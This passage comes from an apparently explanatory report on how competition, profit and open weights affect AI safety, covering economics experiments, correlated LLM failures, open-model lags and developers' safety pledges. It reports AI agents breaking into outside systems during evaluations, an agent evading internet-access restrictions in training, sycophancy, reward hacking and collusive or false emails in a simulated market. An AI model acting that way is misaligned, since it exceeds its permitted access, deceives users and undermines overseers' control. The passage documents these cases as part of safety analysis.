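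The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis with a single effect for all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The rules also give a losing player unusual freedom to choose Unsafe, because only winners can suffer a setback and the choice therefore risks nothing unless it wins them the race.

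Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the most successful strategy is to begin with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 60 per cent, it is better to begin with Unsafe and then copy. The first strategy resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company paces for as long as the other does. The simulation fits the real players best when it includes a good deal of random behaviour, so it only roughly describes what they did.

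The experiment doesn't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Someone developing the technology alone might also have chosen Unsafe, which pays more in every round. The experiment also doesn't show what effect a third or a tenth competitor would have. An Unsafe player risked only their own earnings, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people. This gives a selfish developer less reason to be careful than these players had, but it gives a conscientious developer more reason.

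### Competition and moral behaviour

Other experimenters have compared people who compete with people who don't. In the best known experiment, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had people choose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. According to their summary, quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), people trading in a market were much more willing to let the mouse die than people deciding alone, and the price of a life fell dramatically in a market with many traders. Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* reports that this larger market had nine sellers, nine mice and seven buyers, and that 76 per cent of the sellers let their mouse die for €10 or less.

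This may be evidence that more competitors bring less care, but the comparison doesn't separate three influences on a seller in a crowded market: seeing other people trade, possibly feeling less responsible for the result, and having to compete on price to sell at all. Breyer and Weimann (2013) reject Falk and Szech's interpretation altogether, arguing in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way.

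In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) ran 45 experiments at once and showed how little a single one can settle. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, chose 50 of the 95 designs at random, and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of the designs and, within it, to a version with or without competition. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival did, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, people either competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen or did the same task without pay, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

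Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. If one person who had competed and one who had not were picked at random, the one who had competed would have behaved less morally about 52 per cent of the time.

The results also varied between designs by far more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs. If the effects follow a normal distribution, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten equally reasonable experiments. Four designs showed clear harm and one showed a clear benefit. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no convincing evidence of any effect.

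In 26 of the designs, behaving badly helped a person win, as cutting corners might help an AI developer. Results in these designs did not differ clearly from those in the other 19, although Huber and colleagues say they had limited power to detect a difference. The experiments make it hard to argue that competition reliably makes people behave worse. But they all took place online, between strangers and for small sums, so they do not rule out a larger effect on managers with billions of dollars at stake.

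Losing may affect people's behavior more than competing does. In The Conversation (2023), one of the 45 teams described having people play a number-guessing game and then measuring their honesty. The losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The team found this in an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet replicated, and with 45 teams looking at their own data, at least one was likely to find a striking pattern by chance. Still, the result is consistent with the claim that falling behind makes players reckless. If both are right, a losing developer is more worrying than a winning one.

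### Owners who want profit sooner

The stakes are much higher for real companies, and some of the best evidence on the profit motive comes from American nursing homes bought by private equity funds. These funds buy companies mostly with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. Their managers typically keep a fifth of the profits, so they have a strong incentive to raise a company's value quickly.

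Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 nursing homes bought by private equity funds, using the records of 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. They compared how each home changed after the purchase with how other for-profit homes changed over the same period. In a simple version of this comparison, patients' chance of dying during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by about 2 per cent.

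That figure probably understates the harm, because the homes took in healthier patients after the purchase. Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by using the distance between where patients lived and the nursing homes. People usually choose a nursing home near where they live, so those who live closer to a fund-owned home are more likely to enter one, for reasons that have little to do with how ill they are. Using only these differences in distance, the researchers found that going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of death by 11 per cent. About one in six patients die in this period, so the increase amounts to nearly two extra deaths per hundred patients.

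The estimate has changed little between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10 per cent and calculated that this amounted to 20,150 lives lost over twelve years, a total the later summary omits. The journal article by Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) keeps the 11 per cent estimate.

After a purchase, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3 per cent less time with each patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk. Interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell most in homes that had large debts or got an unusually large share of their income from Medicare.

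Since the other homes in the comparison were also run for profit, the study did not test whether charities would do better. It shows that a stronger and more urgent desire for profit can kill people, at least where customers can't easily tell good care from bad and someone else pays most of the bill. The average home gets 75 per cent of its revenue from the government, and patients respond little, if at all, to published quality ratings. Gupta and colleagues cite other studies in which private equity improved product quality and workplace safety, mostly in industries where customers are better informed and governments pay less of the cost. They also caution that funds don't choose homes at random, and found that some patients benefited slightly.

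Customers of AI companies have a similar problem judging safety. But investors in frontier developers have so far tolerated years of losses, so they may put less pressure on managers to save money quickly. The nursing-home results are a better guide to what might happen if investors stopped tolerating losses.

### Companies short of money

Profit can also pay for safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. An airline's operating margin is roughly the share of its revenue left after running costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with a 7.4 per cent lower accident rate the following year. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

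This estimate is imprecise, but Rose gets a larger and more precise one when she compares each airline with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the result is due to some airlines having good managers who achieve both profits and safety. She suggests other explanations. An airline may be unable to borrow enough for new aircraft or better training, or it may be so close to bankruptcy that it has little left to lose from a crash. Passengers may also find it hard to tell that an airline has cut back on safety, so it can save money now and damage its reputation only later.

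The connection between profit and safety seems strongest among small airlines, but Rose found no clear effect of profits on accidents at the largest ones. Accidents are too rare to establish this difference firmly, so she also looked at less serious incidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher margins went with slightly more reported incidents, although airlines may differ in how honestly they report. Rose thinks the difference may arise because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because government inspectors watch them more closely.

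BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study that complicates this account. Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. A company just short of its goal can reach it with a small saving, whereas one far short can't and one far ahead doesn't need to, though Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

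Rose measured how much money an airline made, while Madsen measured how close it came to what it expected to make, so an airline with thin margins may be well ahead of its goal and a highly profitable one just short of it. The two studies do seem to conflict over airlines having an unusually bad year. Rose would expect these airlines to be more dangerous, and Madsen would expect them to be less so.

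If small AI developers behave like Rose's small airlines, many struggling companies would be more dangerous than the same number of prosperous ones. A theoretical model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a related result, that extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms. But airlines are an unusually favourable case for the idea that profitable companies are careful. A crash kills an airline's own customers and is widely reported, and federal rules limit how far any airline can cut back on safety. A rich AI developer faces less of this pressure and can spend its extra money on developing AI faster.

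### More competitors

The nursing-home and airline studies examine the effects of how much owners want money and how much money a company has. Learning whether the number of developers affects safety requires comparing markets with many competitors to markets with few.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compared private businesses that test vehicle emissions in New York State and found that those with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone else. Businesses with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, because the driver could easily go elsewhere next time. The businesses' locations were not random, so areas with more competitors may differ in other ways, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible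 reason for the leniency.

Competition seems to have the opposite effect in nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity made nurses more available in markets with many competing homes and less available in markets with few. Patients are harmed themselves when they get too little care, so a home that cuts its staff is more likely to lose them if there is a better home nearby.

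The airline industry is a rougher comparison. In 1978 the United States loosened its regulation of airlines' business decisions, and new companies entered the market. Rose's data show no increase in accident risk afterwards. But safety regulation remained in force and aircraft were becoming safer throughout the period, so this doesn't show that competition itself was harmless. Rose says her results are not an argument for or against deregulation.

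These results fit together if competition makes companies give customers more of what they want. Patients want nurses, passengers want to arrive safely, and drivers want a certificate. A crowded market may therefore make an AI developer's coding assistant more reliable but weaken the safeguards that protect people other than the user. None of these studies includes anything like a prize for being first, so they provide little evidence about whether an extra developer would speed up a race. They also concern local or national markets with many companies, where one more competitor changes much less than a fourth frontier developer would.

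### Who pays the inspector

The emissions testers were businesses that the state relied on to check other people's cars, so they resemble AI auditors more than AI developers. Their leniency suggests that competition among auditors could be dangerous if developers choose their own auditors, because an auditor who reports problems may lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a way to make pollution audits more accurate in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also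 paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the reformed system reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution. The plants' owners wanted profit as much as before and had as many competitors. The reform worked by making it harder to hide pollution from the regulator. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not say how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were paid and how much from the repeated measurements.

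The experiment is encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to check AI companies, but the auditors in Gujarat had an easier job. They could take a sample from a chimney, compare it with a legal limit, and have someone else repeat the measurement. AI auditors have no agreed limit for most of the dangers that worry people, and two auditors might reach different conclusions because they used different tests.

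## How models from different developers fail, and what open weights change

Using models from different developers adds protection only to the extent that the models fail on different occasions. Suppose a hospital uses one company's model to draft prescriptions and another's to check them. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, the second will approve the errors it was supposed to catch. Developers face the same problem when they use one model to look for faults in another.

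### Measuring shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

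Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also count the questions on which both models are right, but allow for the fact that two accurate models will often agree anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than two independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means that they always give the same answer. (The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.)

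Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 800 right. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Independent models | Some questions are harder | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 680 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Both choose the same wrong answer | 13 | 27 | 80 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Similarity | 0 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

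The independent models in the first column agree on 653 questions, 640 of them right and 13 wrong. The models in the last column agree on 800, so their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The models in the middle column have no flaw in common, but they fail together twice as often as those in the first column. This is because half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while on the other half each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

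### Better models, more similar mistakes

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models' agreement on errors is only about 2 percentage points higher if they come from the same company, but more than 13 points higher if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design mattered about as much as accuracy.

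One pair, a Google model and a model from the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have got almost none. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. All these models are now well behind the frontier, but later work also finds shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a first study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would arise without a shared flaw, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is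 wrong in the same direction.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this objection to the earlier studies, one of which Garg co-wrote. They estimate each model's ability and the difficulty of each answer option. If a wrong answer is so tempting that most models choose it, their method treats this as a feature of the question, not as evidence that the models are alike. With this change, the correlations between models shrink substantially, and some become slightly negative.

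The method can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, because a question they all got wrong counted as hard. The similarity appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement. They can't say whether the models on the smaller leaderboard are nearly independent or so alike that nobody can tell a hard question from a shared flaw.

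The second model misses the error whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If some prescriptions are hard to check, the hospital needs a better model, whoever makes it. If the models share a flaw because their developers trained them in the same way, a model from a developer that uses other methods could help.

Some evidence suggests that such differences help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with an ordinary file-compression method. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together, so this roughly measures how alike two models' writing is. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much correlated failure above chance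 as pairs whose writing was most alike. Every pair faced the same questions, so question difficulty can't easily explain the contrast. The relationship is weak, though, with an average correlation of −0.22 after accounting for the models' ability and for similarity in what their answers mean.

### What a second model adds

Software engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most versions agree on. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

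*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, running 48 working programs from several companies' coding tools on a million inputs each. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

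Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. But one very bad program inflated the single-program average by accounting for more than half of all the failures. The others averaged about 173. Voting therefore helped more against one unusually poor program than against mistakes that several programs shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Among programs that had passed a few basic tests, 88 per cent were fully correct, and voting among five of them raised this to 91 per cent. Voting achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the five programs came from a mixture of models, but only 24 per cent when they all came from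 the same model. Mixing models therefore helped, but no mixed pair beat the best single model, which was fully correct 98 per cent of the time.

Adding more models eventually stops helping. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that when models' errors are correlated, a group's error rate may stay above zero no matter how many models it contains. For example, if every model is wrong about the same 3 per cent of questions, a vote among a thousand of them will get those questions wrong too.

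Even a small overlap in failures greatly increases the risk when safety depends on at least one system working. If five AI services each fail on 5 per cent of days, independently of one another, they will almost never all fail on the same day. But if a shared flaw causes one of those five percentage points, all five will fail together on about one day in 100.

A checker model from a different company may still make similar mistakes to the model it checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a Gemma model, from Google, as an auditor of decisions by Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest Qwen model's errors were more like the Gemma model's than like those of a smaller Qwen model. The most helpful combination paired a model reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one. The study tried only six arrangements, so this may not hold generally.

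AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model, made by Meta. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 per cent right to the small Qwen model's 41 per cent. Across nine judges, similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This is a problem for a company that trusts an AI auditor because a competitor made it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the argument to software security and warns that if similar models write a program, defend it and test it for weaknesses, all three may overlook the same flaw.

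### Why models resemble one another

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three causes. Large developers all train on much of the public internet, use similar methods to make models helpful, and build on the same basic design, the transformer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with ability among models trained to follow instructions, and that changing the basic design might not make models much more diverse. If so, data and later training may matter more than design.

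Researchers also move between companies and take their methods with them. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI. Developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, so one shortage or hardware fault could affect them all, though sharing suppliers does not by itself make their models similar. Some developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of models trained on the same model's outputs share more weaknesses with one another than the models they started from did.

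Most of these studies measure wrong answers, but a model that gets exam questions right can still deceive its user or help a criminal. Models seem to differ more in these respects. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models from different organisations with similar scores on knowledge tests had different safety scores, which suggests that a developer's choices affect safety separately from ability.

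A model's developer is a poor guide to how that model will behave. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had models run simulated businesses and counted emails that proposed collusion, made false claims or were otherwise misaligned. The share of misaligned emails averaged 15 per cent across five Anthropic models and 11 per cent across three from OpenAI. Within each company, the standard deviation was about 13 percentage points, much larger than the difference between the two averages. Some models sent very few emails, so their individual rates are unreliable.

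None of these studies directly measures whether two companies' safeguards fail on the same occasions. Their results make it unwise to assume that the safeguards fail independently, but they don't rule out that two companies are better than one.

### When developers share a tester

Companies can also share a weakness outside their models. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during another evaluation. Meta and Google both named Irregular as their testing partner.

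The fact that two developers named Irregular does not establish whose mistake caused the breaches. In a test of hacking skill, a model is told to break into a simulated company. If the test environment is accidentally connected to the internet, the model may break into a real company instead. A contractor that made this mistake could put every developer that hired it at risk of such a breach, however different their models were. But a trustworthy model would stop if it realised it had reached a real company. If several developers' models realised this and carried on, the models also share a flaw.

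Suppose each tester has a 10 per cent chance each year of leaving such a gap. If three developers use three separate testers, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one developer is exposed and a 0.1 per cent chance that all three are. If they share a tester that sets up every client's tests in the same way, both chances are 10 per cent. Sharing therefore makes accidents less frequent but larger. A shared tester can also repair the setup for all its clients after one of them has an accident.

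Sharing is riskier when developers are looking for dangers. If one company tests three developers' models and its method misses a kind of deception, all three developers will miss it. Three clean reports would be less reassuring to a regulator than they seemed, because all three would depend on the same method. Developers could keep the benefits of a specialist tester by having a different company repeat some of its tests and check that the test environment is sealed off.

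### How far open models trail closed ones

Releasing a model's weights spreads its abilities as well as its flaws, so the danger depends partly on how capable open models are. Researchers often measure their capability as a lag, the time since the best closed models were at the same level.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates individual models,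 including one from a Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers cyber skills and suggests that the gap is not closing steadily.

| Source | Skills | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
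| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap depend on the tests used. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and the post notes that poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both Epoch and CAISI test models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

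A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76 per cent in a test of whether models can exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent, which was still better than GLM-5.2.

### Safeguards that users can remove

CAISI describes GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or offensive cyber operations. The Decoder reports that the model helped with both without objecting.

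CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, since by its own description it represents American interests abroad and works towards American dominance of international standards. The Kimi K3 result is more convincing because the British institute took part in the testing. But a comparison between Chinese open models and American closed ones can't show that openness causes weak safeguards, because the developers also differ in their priorities, their resources and the laws they face. A fairer test would compare open and closed models from the same company, such as OpenAI or Google, which have both released open models.

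There is still good reason to expect openness itself to matter. A company that keeps its model closed can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and block customers who misuse it. Once anyone can download the weights, only the refusal training is sure to go with them, and users can remove that by training the model further. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that open models' safeguards are easy to bypass. A high safeguard score for an open model is therefore mainly evidence that it resists people who don't try very hard to misuse it.

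A developer also can't recall released weights. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A developer that finds a similar fault in an open model can publish a better version, but it can't delete the copies that people already have. If thousands of products use the old version, each keeps the flaw until its owner replaces the model. A developer should therefore be more confident in a model's safety before releasing its weights than before selling access to it.

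### Open weights in safety research

Open weights also help people find these problems. Much of the research on correlated failure relied on open models. Kim and colleagues could look up the size and basic design of each model on the larger leaderboard because those models were open, but they often lacked this information for commercial models. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, all of them open models. They also carried out 180 training runs to study how a strong model learns from a weaker one, and found that the strong model gained more when the two made different mistakes. Outsiders can't repeat that kind of experiment with a closed model unless its developer provides a way to train it.

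Researchers can still learn a lot about closed models by asking them questions. Tieman and Markou, Nogueira and colleagues, and Ron and colleagues all treated the models they studied as black boxes. Open weights matter most for experiments that retrain a model or examine its internals. These examples show that some safety research would be much harder without open weights, but they do not show how much safety research as a whole depends on them.

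Such research may not need the most dangerous models. If a study works equally well on last year's model, keeping the newest weights private does little to hinder researchers. Studying dangers that appear only in the most capable models does require access to them, but a developer could give selected researchers supervised access to the weights without publishing them. The developer could then exclude critics it found inconvenient, a problem that public release avoids. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that open models also make collaboration easier and let users adapt a model to their own needs.

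### The risk a release adds

Some of the people who do harm with an open model would have managed without it, so releasing the model causes only part of that harm. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 would-be attackers can succeed with the tools already available, and 50 could succeed with a new open model. Releasing it lets 30 more attackers succeed. If an equally capable open model is already available, the release adds few or none.

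Releasing a model's weights can add risk even when a closed model has the same abilities, because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and block accounts. The added risk is small if those safeguards are easy to get around and large if they work well, so weaker safeguards on closed models strengthen the case for open ones.

With many developers, this reasoning can allow risk to grow a lot in small steps. Five companies might release open models, each of which lets six more attackers succeed than the one before. Every company could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, yet the number of successful attackers would have risen from 20 to 50. A regulator would have to compare each model with what was available at some fixed date, as well as with the latest rival model, to notice the increase.

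A company that withholds its model's weights mostly delays public access to the model's capabilities until someone else releases a comparable model. According to AISI's July figures, new cyber skills appear in open models four to seven months after they appear in closed ones. That may be long enough for defenders to find and repair many software flaws using the closed models, but it is far too short to install the air filters that Buterin proposes as a defence against pandemics.

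## What developers have done when safety cost money

Frontier developers had to choose between safety and money several times in 2025 and 2026. They weakened promises that might have forced them to stop training or hold back a model, but some later took such steps anyway.

A company's reason for pausing matters as much as the length of the pause. After a public accident, pausing may be the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits and new laws. A company that pauses when nothing has gone wrong and no law requires it gives better evidence that it will put safety before profit.

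### Promises that depend on rivals

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of the promises in these frameworks were voluntary, so the companies could rewrite them.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than that developer's.

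A serious argument for this clause is that if a rival's model will already help a criminal make a weapon, strict safeguards at OpenAI mostly send the criminal to the rival. Companies use the same reasoning to justify releasing open weights, and it has the same weakness. Suppose two careful companies each block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a third releases a similar model that blocks 60 per cent. If both careful companies had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 70 per cent and still be stricter than the third, so the standard for all of them would depend on the least careful company.

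Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In Gan's race model, one cautious developer out of three brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, which gives some support to the idea that pausing alone achieves little. But the temptation to cut corners is greatest when a company lacks a comfortable lead, and the new policy doesn't require a pause then.

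Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, lists Google DeepMind and Meta alongside these two companies as having weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies, accuses them on the Future of Life Institute's website of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His accusation is harsher than OpenAI's clause warrants, because the clause permits weaker safeguards only under certain conditions, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

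By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute points out that they would slow or pause only if several well-funded companies in the United States and China stopped at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

### A model that users liked

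OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o was less deliberate than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as a plain case of profit beating safety. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon began posting examples of the model praising obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this had happened. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened an existing one that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI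 released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

Managers had figures showing that customers liked the update, but only a few people's impressions that something was wrong. Nothing in this account suggests that they knowingly accepted a danger in return for money. But a company that measures its customers' approval more carefully than its products' faults will tend to favour profit even if nobody chooses to.

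Customers also pushed in that direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

That same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They claim that GPT-4o encouraged their son and that the company rushed the model's original release in 2024 to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have since brought similar claims against OpenAI and Google. The claims against OpenAI are unproven, and they concern GPT-4o in general more than the April update. If the families win, harm to vulnerable users will start to cost developers money.

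### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more expensive, and most of them followed accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A wider pause followed in September. An agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed American government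 websites over the summer, but in both accounts OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because the company acted on its own test results before the public had used the model. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among OpenAI's new models on 19 November. Customers therefore waited about three to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. The September pause can't have lasted more than about eight weeks either, since customers were using GPT-6.2 by 19 November.

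Those weeks may have been useful. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task, in tests by the safety company Gray Swan. It did so 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios. There is no matching figure for GPT-6.1, so it isn't clear how much the delay contributed to this result.

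Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so the example supported his argument that companies can be left to decide for themselves.

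### The call to slow down together

People in the industry had begun to say publicly that they couldn't slow down enough alone. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", but that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He had become convinced that more caution was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause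 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

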